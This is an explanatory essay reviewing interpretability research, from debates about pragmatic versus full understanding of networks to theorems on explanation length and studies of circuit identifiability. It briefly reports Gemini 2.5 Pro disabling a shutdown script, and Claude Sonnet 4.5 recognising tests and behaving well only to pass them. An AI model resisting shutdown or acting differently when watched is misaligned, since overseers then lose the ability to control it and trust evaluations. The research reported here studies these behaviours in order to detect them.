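The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. When researchers remove one part of a network to see what it does, other parts often compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders miss some of a model's activity, and this error shows no sign of going away. Newer systems also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so there is much more to explain. Meanwhile, researchers had done useful things with a very incomplete understanding of their models.

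The team's 2024 work on sparse autoencoders influenced it most. It had judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity from a small number of patterns. The measurements improved, but nobody could say how much an improvement mattered. The team learned more by trying the autoencoders on particular tasks. It had expected a classifier built from a few readable patterns to do better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were good, however, at finding things nobody was looking for, such as signs inside a model of whether it has learned facts about a given person or thing.

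The team now recommends that researchers choose a goal and then a "proxy task", something they can measure on existing models that would show progress towards the goal. These are some of its examples:

| Goal | Task on an existing model |
|---|---|
| Stop models from behaving differently when people test them | Take a model that does this and try to suppress the difference |
| Understand what is going on inside a model | One group trains a hidden goal into a model, and another group tries to discover it |
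| Find out whether alarming behaviour has a harmless cause | Find the smallest change to the prompt that stops it |
| Uncover knowledge that a model withholds | Extract harmful knowledge from a model trained to refuse |

It also advises trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They stopped there, without looking inside the network.

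This is good evidence about how to stop the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the behaviour was harmless, because a model that resisted shutdown whenever its orders were at all ambiguous would have passed the same test.

The team doesn't think simple methods always work. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* suggests that looking inside a model is worthwhile when developers lack the data for ordinary training methods or cannot judge the model's behaviour well enough to use them. Interpretability is unlikely to help them build a better classifier if they have plenty of representative examples.

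One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, let alone within ten years. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and thinks some people should do it, but expects too many researchers already prefer such work because they enjoy it.

### The case for still aiming at full understanding

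Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, thinks the field should keep trying to understand networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each attempt reveals little and may mislead. Complete understanding is more like using a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a program while it runs and can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this advantage matters most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming against its developers.

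Gao also worries about future models. A developer who fixes a model without knowing why the fix works doesn't know when the fix will stop working. He compares this to changing a program's settings at random until it runs again.

The DeepMind team had complained that ambitious research lacked meaningful measures of progress. Gao thinks such measures exist. For example, researchers can replace some of a network's activity with what their descriptions predict and see how much worse the network does. Every existing method scores exactly zero by the strictest measures he knows, so researchers have to use less strict measures. Gao sees the zero scores as room for improvement, but a sceptic could equally see them as a sign that the goal is unachievable.

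A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether full understanding is a coherent goal. Suppose a researcher says that the loan network refuses people because of their income. To be certain, she would have to account for the whole network to show that nothing else in it ever overrides income, and no person can keep that much detail in mind. If she settles for being fairly sure, it is unclear how her aim differs from a pragmatist's.

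This objection brings the two sides closer, but they still disagree about how to judge an incomplete account. The DeepMind team would judge it by whether it helps with a task, and Gao by how accurately it matches the network. Gao could be right that accurate accounts of today's models will be worth more later, but no test on today's models can establish this.

### Whether complex systems have mechanisms people can use

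In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) advise planning on the assumption that Gao's project will fail. They describe large networks as complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts with weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists don't usually explain such systems part by part. Meteorologists, for example, forecast the weather without tracing every molecule.

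The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but people want an explanation about a paragraph long, which is less than a kilobyte and more than a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott, like Rudin, doubt that anyone would need the large model if such a short account captured its behaviour. They also argue that a shortened account leaves out the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that these are often the dangerous ones.

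People who hold this view think the field's record supports it. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing a single ability in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they changed the format of the task slightly, the parts they had identified performed worse, so other parts must have been involved.

The argument about size is a reason to doubt any one-paragraph explanation of a whole model. It doesn't rule out a short, true account of one behaviour, such as the 12-node circuit for closing quotation marks in OpenAI's sparse transformer. However, the Chinchilla study shows that such an account can cover less than it seems to.

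Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work "top-down". Their favoured method, *representation engineering*, identifies patterns of activity across many neurons that go with a characteristic such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. They contrast this with mechanistic work, which they call reductionist.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the charge because mechanisms exist at many levels. When neuroscientists explain how an animal sees, the firing of a neuron is one step in the mechanism, but the firing also has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Neither description is more mechanistic or more real than the other, and researchers can choose the level that suits their purpose, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

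This is a good answer to the charge of reductionism, because a mechanism can include patterns across thousands of neurons. The worry about rare cases remains, since higher-level descriptions usually leave out more detail, but it applies at least as much to representation engineering, which may use a single pattern to stand for something as complicated as honesty.

### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also think researchers are looking at the wrong level. Some researchers try to find beliefs, desires or intentions in language models by matching these everyday terms to patterns of activity or circuits. Friedman and Duede consider such methods too fragile, and want researchers to combine them with severe tests of how models behave in many realistic settings.

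Suppose a researcher finds a pattern that is active whenever a chatbot lies in a card game, and she might want to call it an intention to deceive. On Friedman and Duede's approach, she would first need to know whether the pattern is also active when the chatbot deceives in other settings, such as when it hides a mistake from a customer. If it isn't, the pattern may have more to do with card games than with deception.

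Neuroscientists have had a similar debate. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* points out that a brain in a dish could produce many patterns of activity, but only some of them matter in an animal that is behaving naturally. Experimenters who choose unnatural tasks may therefore study circuits that the animal hardly uses.

Williams and colleagues agree that studying behaviour is part of the search for mechanisms, because unusual mistakes can be signs of a particular procedure. For Zhong's team, the blind spot of the Pizza procedure was such a sign.

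However, behaviour is a poor guide if a model can recognise when it is being tested. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0% with its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%. More realistic tests might also have revealed the misbehaviour, but they are hard to write and get harder to write as models improve.

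### Usefulness without any standard of truth

Sarkar argues that a model can be wrong about what exists and still be useful. Astronomers used the theory of epicycles for centuries to predict the positions of the planets fairly accurately, even though it wrongly had them moving around the Earth. But they could tell that the theory was useful only by comparing its predictions with where the planets appeared.

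The same distinction applies to the bank's letter. Suppose telling people their income is too low stops them from complaining, whatever the network relied on. The letter is then useful to the bank, but it is useful to the applicant only if a higher income would improve her score. She needs a true claim about how the score responds to income, though not a correct description of the network's layers. Krishnan's goals also depend on truth, since trust in a model is justified only if there is good evidence that the model is reliable.

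DeepMind's tasks work best when somebody knows the right answer. For example, researchers who train a hidden goal into a model can check whether their colleagues have found it. Without such a check, a method can succeed at a task and still mislead people. DeepMind's example is a lie detector that detects only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss lies that a model doesn't openly admit.

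In Anthropic's experiment, the meaning of the 8% misbehaviour rate depends on what the subtraction did. If it stopped the model from recognising tests, 8% is an estimate of how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect one. If it just disrupted the model's judgement, the misbehaviour was a side effect, and the true rate could be close to zero. Developers need to know which happened before they can use the figure to decide whether the model is safe to release. The DeepMind team describes distinguishing these possibilities as a core difficulty. One check is to subtract other patterns of the same size that have nothing to do with tests and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

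## Whether an explanation can be both short and exact

Rudin argued informally that any simpler explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. Other researchers have since tried to prove how long an exact explanation has to be, how much error a shorter one must contain, and how hard it is to find either. Their theorems rule some things out, but less than these researchers claim.

### The shortest program

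The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line loop can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the string.

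The *conditional* complexity C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. If y is x written backwards, C(y|x) is small however long x is.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, use this idea to prove a lower limit on the length of exact explanations. For any model, input x, output y and exact explanation e of how the model responds to x,

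−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

- Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives output y to input x. The first term, −log Q(y|x), is the model's *log-loss* in bits. It is 1 if the model gave y a probability of 1/2, and 10 if it gave y a probability of 1/1,024, so a good model has a low log-loss on correct outputs.
- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits that any character takes up. For plain English text, L is 7.
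- c is a constant. It depends on the programming language and on the program that interprets explanations, but not on the model, the input or the output.

Here, an explanation e is exact if a fixed program can calculate from it the probability of every possible output, to any desired precision.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program for y. Someone who has x and e can calculate all the probabilities, and a standard code can then pick out y using about −log Q(y|x) more bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to print y, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. The term with the 2 accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

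Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot all hold:

1. The task is complex, meaning that the correct outputs have a high C(y|x).
2. The model performs well.
3. The explanation is exact.
4. People can understand the explanation.

The only assumption needed about understanding is that nobody can understand an explanation that is too long, so understanding is left undefined. A long explanation with a regular pattern is not an exception, because the pattern could be used to write a shorter version.

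### What the explanation has to contain

Roughly speaking, an exact explanation must contain whatever the model knows about the answer that nobody could work out from the question. These examples leave the constant aside:

| Output | Shortest program | Log-loss | Minimum length of an exact explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 coin flips, which no model can predict | 8,000 bits | 8,000 bits | 0 |
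| 8,000 incompressible bits that the model mostly knows | 8,000 bits | 1,000 bits | About 7,000 bits, or 1,000 characters |
| The first 8,000 binary digits of π, all correct | 500 bits, say | 0 | About 500 bits, or 70 characters |
| A correct "yes" or "no" | About 1 bit | 0 | About 1 bit |

A formula is enough to explain the digits of π, and the coin flips can be explained by saying "each side is equally likely", because the model has no information about them.

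The most demanding example requires an explanation of only 1,000 characters, which takes less than a minute to read at the average speed Suzuki and Wang cite (238 words a minute, with 4.6 characters to a word). A program can always print y by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) can't exceed the length of y by more than a constant. The theorem therefore never requires the explanation of one response to be much longer than the response, and it requires almost no length for a bank's "no" or a score of 0.794.

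The constant c weakens the theorem further. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, c is negative, and its magnitude is at least three times the length of the program that interprets explanations. A 300-byte interpreter would cancel all 7,000 bits, and a program that could interpret English would be far longer.

The interpreter stands for what the reader already knows, which can greatly shorten an exact explanation. Suppose a language model correctly gives the birthdays of 100,000 people. Specifying one day in 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so an exact explanation of the whole list, treated as a single output, needs about 850,000 bits, or nearly two hours of reading. But a reader who owns a biographical dictionary needs only the sentence "it gives the person's real birthday". The theorem counts the dictionary as part of the interpreter.

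The birthdays also show that the theorem applies more strongly to explanations of everything a model does than to those of single responses. A model that stores many unrelated facts has no short, exact and complete explanation for a reader who doesn't know them.

Suzuki and Wang also let a model's internal activity count as part of its output, which can raise the limit considerably. If a model produces 250,000 internal numbers of 16 bits each while choosing one word, an exact account of them could need up to 4 million bits, or almost nine hours of reading. But few people want every number reproduced exactly. For example, Nanda's team explained how a network does addition, and their explanation did not reproduce the noise in its neurons.

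### What follows for regulators

Suzuki and Wang say that governments should design AI rules on the premise that explanations will never be completely faithful. This is sensible advice about explanations of everything a chatbot might write. But the premise doesn't follow for a single loan refusal, because their theorem doesn't rule out a short and exact explanation of one. The theorem also doesn't cover explanations that are almost exact, which Suzuki and Wang leave to future work.

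Their advice also assumes that tasks such as writing text are complex in the required sense. Nobody can measure this, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang instead point out that computers wrote poor text until researchers built very large models. That is decent evidence, but a failure to find a short program doesn't prove that there is none. For example, the network that multiplies looked disorderly until someone reordered the numbers.

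A task can be almost the same as a simple one, except that a tiny amount of probability has moved between two outputs, one of which takes a very long program to specify. An exact description of this task must be long, but a model with a short exact explanation predicts almost as well as any model could. This is encouraging for people who prefer simple models, because it means a complex task needs a complex model only if the complexity makes a real difference to the predictions.

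### Trading error for length

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) also considers inexact explanations. Rao defines an explanation as a function that imitates the model and is simple enough for people to interpret, with simplicity again measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Rao proves that any explanation much simpler than the function the model computes must differ from the model on at least one input. This formalizes Rudin's argument.

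The first claim is true almost by definition, because an exact imitation of a function is the same function. The claim is about the function a network computes, not its weights, and a network with billions of weights may compute a simple function. For example, if a network always adds correctly modulo 113, one sentence explains its answers exactly for all 12,769 pairs of inputs, even though its weights would fill many pages.

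The second claim is weak, because "at least one input" may be a single input in a trillion. If the bank's network gives scores to three decimal places, Rao's theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation is off by at least 0.001 for some possible applicant. This minimum error doesn't grow as the explanation gets simpler. Rao uses the theorem to argue that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error, but the theorem doesn't show that the error has to be more than negligible.

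How much error a short explanation must contain depends on how regular the model's behaviour is. Imagine a model that gives "yes" or "no" to a million applicants. In the worst case its answers are completely random. A standard result in information theory says that an explanation which gets a fraction δ of them wrong then needs about

1,000,000 × (1 − H(δ)) bits, where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

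Now imagine instead that the model follows a simple rule, such as refusing everyone whose debts exceed half their income, with 1,000 random exceptions.

| Share of wrong answers allowed | Random answers | Simple rule with 1,000 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 bits | The rule and about 11,400 bits |
| 0.1% | 988,600 bits | The rule |
| 10% | 531,000 bits | The rule |
| 25% | 189,000 bits | The rule |

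An explanation of random answers must get much longer for every gain in accuracy. For the model with a rule, one line gets 99.9% of the answers right, and almost all of the remaining length lists exceptions. Whether to leave the exceptions out depends on who they are. Hendrycks and Hiscott worried that the rare cases are often the dangerous ones, and the 1,000 exceptions might be exactly the people with grounds to complain.

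Rao makes a stronger claim about random answers: even an explanation nearly as long as the full list must get at least a quarter of them wrong. This can't be right, because an explanation that copied 60% of the list and guessed "no" for the rest would get about half of the remaining 40% wrong, which is only 20% of the full list. Rao's method of proof establishes the claim only for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the list.

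Rao also argues that explanations grow exponentially longer as the number of input variables increases, because one can describe any smooth function by dividing the range of each variable into small steps and listing the output for each combination. With ten variables and 32 steps each, the list has about 10¹⁵ entries. This shows that such a list is sufficient, but not that every smooth function needs one. Some do, because their values can go up or down independently for each combination. But the average of ten variables is also a smooth function, and "take the average" explains it exactly. Rao does point out that real data often fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, which makes the necessary list much shorter.

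An explanation that covers only a small range of inputs can be short and accurate but still useless. Suppose an applicant scores 0.794, and a $1,000 change in income never changes anyone's score by more than 0.01. Then "the score is about 0.794" is accurate to within 0.01 for everyone who differs from her only by earning up to $1,000 more or less. This explanation is useless to her because it doesn't tell her what the score depends on.

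Rao's practical advice is better than the theorems behind it. A company can't tell when it has complied with a rule that demands "full explainability". Rao recommends that regulators state which inputs an explanation must cover, how complex it may be and how much error they will accept, and that they base these limits on the explanation's purpose.

### One number for each input variable

Feature attribution methods produce very short explanations, with one number for each input variable. People often read these numbers as answers to "what if" questions, such as whether an applicant's score would change if her income rose. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of these methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

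The methods in this family are *complete*, which means that the numbers for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline. The baseline might be the training data or an all-black image. The methods are also *linear*, which means that if a model just adds up a separate contribution from each variable, each variable gets the number it would get by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

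A model with a single input variable is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, whatever the model outputs for values in between.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 4x up to x = 0.5, then 3 − 2x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
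| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| 4x up to x = 0.5, then 4 − 4x | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output falls steeply |

Someone who sees an attribution of 1 cannot tell which of the two models she has. If she answers "it will rise" 70% of the time, she will be right 70% of the time about the first model and 30% about the second. However often she gives that answer, the two rates add up to 100%, so she does no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem extends to models with many variables if the models can bend like those in the table, as ordinary neural networks can, and the baseline includes inputs outside the range that the question is about.

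People do make this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied eligibility rules for clinical trials and took attributions close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The last model in the table also has an attribution of zero, but its output is very sensitive to the input.

The theorem shows how the methods can fail, but a given network might not bend in these ways. The methods work well on linear models, for example. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on eight standard datasets, including tables and images, the methods could also fail on average. Simply measuring the slope of the output at the input was often more reliable for questions about small changes.

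Attributions can also fail for very simple models. *Sum-of-Parts*, a 2023 paper on scoring groups of inputs, proves that standard attributions cannot represent certain simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, but that group scores can. Suppose a model approves people only if they have both a job and a bank account. Giving each a score of 0.5 wrongly suggests that a job alone gets someone halfway to approval. A single score of 1 for the pair describes the model correctly.

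The bank can answer the applicant's question even more simply by adding $1,000 to her income, running the network again and reporting the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this general approach of testing the model directly. The new score is a short and exact answer that takes one extra calculation, but it won't necessarily answer every other question about her income.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

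A network may have a short and accurate explanation that nobody can find. Suppose a network has 100 parts and a researcher wants the smallest circuit that reproduces some behaviour. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of parts, or about 10³⁰, so she can't try them all.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proved that many versions of this search are intractable even for plain feedforward networks. Unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are false, no algorithm can solve every case of these problems in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. Many versions remain intractable even when an approximate solution is acceptable.

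Even a short explanation can be hard to check for exactness. Neurons can compute "and", "or" and "not", so an engineer can build a network that checks solutions to a logic puzzle, outputting 1 if a proposed solution works and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation "this network always outputs 0" is then exactly right if the puzzle has no solution, and wrong otherwise. A fast method for checking whether explanations are exact, if it worked for every network, could therefore also be used to find out quickly whether any such puzzle has a solution. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Trying every combination of 50 yes-or-no inputs would mean running the network about 10¹⁵ times.

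But these results cover the worst case, including networks deliberately built to be hard to explain. Trained networks may be easier. Engineers routinely use software to solve logic puzzles with many thousands of variables, because the puzzles that come up in practice have structure it can exploit. CORELS can prove that a rule list is the best of an enormous number of candidates, and Nanda's team could check its account of addition on every possible input. Nobody knows how far language models resemble these manageable cases.

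For now, researchers who look for circuits in large networks must use methods without guarantees. Such a method may find a small circuit that isn't the smallest, and the circuit may fail on inputs unlike those used to find it, as many of Drori's pronoun circuits did.

### Exact statements that leave things out

These limits on length apply to explanations that reproduce the model's behaviour, whether exactly or approximately. Most of the explanations people give each other don't do this, and Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. For example, the statement "An applicant's address never affects the score" could be exactly true for every applicant without specifying anyone's score, and it would be no longer for a huge network than for a small one. Rudin's team designed its credit model to make one such statement true: a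 worse result in one group of variables never lowers the overall risk.

Such statements avoid the limits on length because they are incomplete, but they can still be hard to check. Proving that an applicant's address never affects her score in an ordinary network may require ruling out an enormous number of combinations, although a single applicant whose score changes with her address is enough to disprove the claim.

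The theorems show that if a model's behaviour depends on a lot of irregular information, no short text will let a reader who lacks that information work out exactly what the model will do in every case. The bank may therefore be unable to give the applicant such a text about its network. It can still tell her exactly what her score would have been with a higher income, and give her a rule that holds for most applicants, as long as it says how often the rule fails.

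## Whether there is one correct explanation

Two analysts can give the refused applicant different reasons for her score, such as her income and her address, and both can be right. But if the analyst who cites her income also says that her address made no difference, at least one of them is wrong, and the applicant needs to know which.

Researchers also call a unique explanation *identifiable*, the statistical term for a quantity with only one possible value given the data and assumptions. Since 2025, several researchers have tested whether explanations of networks are identifiable. Most are not, though some explanations that seem to compete are compatible.

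### Explanations that can all be true

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) describes two ways to explain a rainbow. A physicist can deduce it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere, or describe how sunlight enters raindrops and bends. Nobody has to choose between the two explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly hold that the best explanation of a network depends on the concepts people already have and what they want to do. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a model needs less detail than someone who must guarantee how it will perform.

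Explanations can also differ in their level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that researchers must fix a level before they compare explanations. If any level is allowed, then, roughly speaking, any two models with the same outputs count as working in the same way. The drawback of fixing a level is that one circuit can have several correct interpretations, each at a different level.

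*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines two explanations as conflicting only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but attribute different procedures to it or place the same procedure in different parts of it.

### Data that fit conflicting explanations

Explanations can easily conflict when they refer to something that nobody has recorded. Suppose 60 of a bank's 200 past borrowers defaulted. One analyst thinks that 50 of them could not pay and 10 chose not to, while another thinks that 10 could not pay and 50 chose not to. The bank recorded only whether people repaid, so its records fit both explanations, as would more records of the same kind.

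*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) puts this in general terms. Let o be what the bank records, z the hidden reason, and p(o) the distribution of the records. An explanation adds q(z|o), the probability of each reason given the records. Whatever q is, summing over the possible reasons gives back the same records:

Σ p(o)q(z|o) = p(o)

The bank therefore cannot use the records to choose one q over another without making further assumptions. The records still support the forecast that about 30% of similar borrowers will default, so data can be enough to identify a forecast but not its explanation.

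A network looks like a much easier case, because nothing in it is hidden. Researchers can record every neuron and change any of them.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. The main task was XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Their main example network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

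They searched for explanations in the two ways common in mechanistic interpretability. A *circuit-first* search removes neurons and connections and checks whether the rest still computes XOR. The researchers then assign each remaining neuron a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fits its activity.

An *algorithm-first* search begins with a formula for XOR and looks for neurons that could carry out its steps. To test a neuron, the researchers run the network on one input and record the neuron's activity. They then run the network on a second input while holding the neuron at the recorded value, and check whether the output matches the formula's prediction. A match is perfect only if the output is as predicted for all 16 pairs of inputs.

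| What they counted in one XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly by themselves | 85 |
| Logical readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Circuit readings in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect ways to place either of two formulas in the network | 159 |

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. No trained network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The numbers fell when a network had to learn several logical tasks at once, but only up to four tasks. A bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 working circuits in its small final layers alone.

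### Which of these explanations really conflict

The counts are alarming, but the team's own examples show that they mix serious conflicts with trivial ones. In another XOR network, these two formulas both passed the algorithm-first test:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

In words, these are "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "it is not true that both are 1 or neither is".

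| A | B | A or B | not (A and B) | First formula | A and B | not (A or B) | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One neuron computes "not (A and B)" under the first formula and "A and B" under the second. In both cases, it separates the input 1, 1 from the other three. The formulas differ only in whether the neuron's high activity counts as 1 or 0, which is a difference in notation. The team tried 56 formulas on this network, and only four passed, these two and two others that repeat an unnecessary step. All four amount to "at least one but not both", so the search was more decisive than it looks.

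A circuit in the same network provides a real conflict. The team's published readings imply that two of its neurons, which I will call left and right here for convenience, have three levels of activity:

| Inputs | Left neuron | Right neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | Above 0.693 |
| One is 1 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | Between 0.230 and 0.693 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | Below 0.230 |

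In this study, an explanation could assign each neuron only two values, so a researcher has to split the three levels of activity into two groups. In one explanation, the left neuron detects whether both inputs are 1 and the right neuron detects whether both are 0. In another, the left neuron detects whether both are 0 and the right neuron detects whether both are 1. Both explanations fit the neurons' activity on every input and are equally simple.

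One more experiment could distinguish the two readings. A researcher could hold the left neuron at the level it has when both inputs are 0, and the right neuron at the level it has when only one input is 1. If the left neuron detects only "both 1" and the right neuron only "both 0", neither detects anything, and the network should output 1. If the roles are reversed, the left neuron detects "both 0", and the network should output 0. No ordinary input produces this combination of levels, so the circuit-first search, which used ordinary inputs, could not tell the readings apart.

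The same gap inflates the counts of readings. The team lists 24 for this circuit, but many differ only over combinations of values that no input produces. Ignoring those differences leaves six readings.

The 85 circuits are a different case, because several parts of a network may each be able to do the same job, much as a house may have two boilers that can each heat it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this *overdetermination* and distinguishes it from *underspecification*, where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations. Two engineers may disagree about which boiler heats the house, but a better explanation covers both boilers and when each one runs.

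### How GPT-2 finds the other name

Language models also have spare parts of this kind. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

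A simple procedure is enough for this task: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced a similar procedure through 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, working backwards from the answer:

- *Duplicate token heads* notice that John has already appeared and pass on the position of the earlier mention.
- *S-inhibition heads* use this signal to turn attention away from John. (The S is for "subject".)
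- *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

Four other classes of head strengthen or counteract the effect of these heads. To test the circuit, the team replaced the activity of each head outside the circuit with that head's average activity over similar sentences that had three unrelated names. With only the circuit intact, the gap between the model's scores for the two names was 87% of its usual size.

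The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" increased how often the model rated the wrong name as more likely, from under 1% of the time to 23%. Repeating John once more had no such effect.

But when Wang and colleagues switched off all three name mover heads, the score gap fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had not been doing this job before, took over. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

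They also introduced a test of completeness to catch such omissions. A complete circuit should perform about as well as the full model when any set of heads is removed from both. The circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but failed when they used an algorithm to search for the most damaging sets. In those cases, the difference between the circuit and the model reached 87% of the original score gap. The researchers acknowledge that their circuit, the best known in a language model, is good but incomplete.

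Later researchers found very different circuits for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two parts of a language model that both solve it perfectly but share only 4.1% of their combined connections. The paper argues that much research on circuits assumes, without saying so, that one mechanism, or nearly one, produces each behaviour.

### 15,840 ways to do one analysis

Researchers who look for circuits have to make many choices, and these differ between published studies. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the choices affect the conclusion for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Mahale's motive was that a company that explains its model to a regulator should expect a second competent analyst to reach a compatible explanation.

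Mahale varied seven choices, including how to search for a circuit, how to switch off the rest of the model and how to measure success. All the options came from published software, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the standard for success. The other 7,561 produced 3,218 different circuits.

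A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers are mainly responsible (early, middle or late) and how widely the work is spread. The most common claims were:

| Claim | Share of analyses |
|---|---|
| Early layers, spread over many parts | 41.1% |
| Late layers, few parts | 28.5% |
| Late layers, a moderate number of parts | 8.7% |
| Six other claims | 21.7% |

Two analyses picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The choice of how to measure success had the most influence, but even if every analysis used the same measure, the disagreement rate would fall only to 59.4%.

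Much of the disagreement was about the circuits' size, which partly depends on how strict an analyst chooses to be. Mahale therefore also dropped size from the claim and compared only circuits with equal numbers of connections. The results still differed about the layers in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of equal size, so the methods find something real about the model.

Mahale tested whether circuits that look different do the same thing by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of sentences, and chance alone would produce about 59.7%, so by this measure the circuits are not interchangeable.

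However, it isn't clear that all 7,561 circuits should count as explanations. A third of them have just ten connections, and accuracy ranged from about 51% for small circuits, hardly better than guessing between two names, to 95% for large ones. Many poor circuits survived because one measure of success is how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is removed. Another is how well the circuit works alone. Analysts who use different measures are asking slightly different questions, so some of the 73.2% is harmless. But 59.4% remains when everyone uses the same measure, so the choice of measure explains only part of it.

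The 27.1% may be too low for a different reason. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections touch nearly every part of the model, so they always led to the same claim. Among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, pairs of the same size disagreed between 34% and 58% of the time.

The study was also done by one person, on one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second model but had not done so when the paper appeared. The safest conclusion is that a published circuit for this task depends heavily on choices that readers may not know about.

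### Separate groups of neurons that change the answer

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested small groups of neurons in newer language models. Answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar) requires knowing that the main character is Simba. Yavuz picked 12 influential neurons and set them to the values they have when the model reads "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then answered "Simba".

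For most of the questions that each model could answer, a selected group of 12 neurons could make the model prefer the wrong answer, while 12 random neurons never did. But the full group was rarely necessary. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group and looked for pairs of subsets that shared no neurons but could each have this effect.

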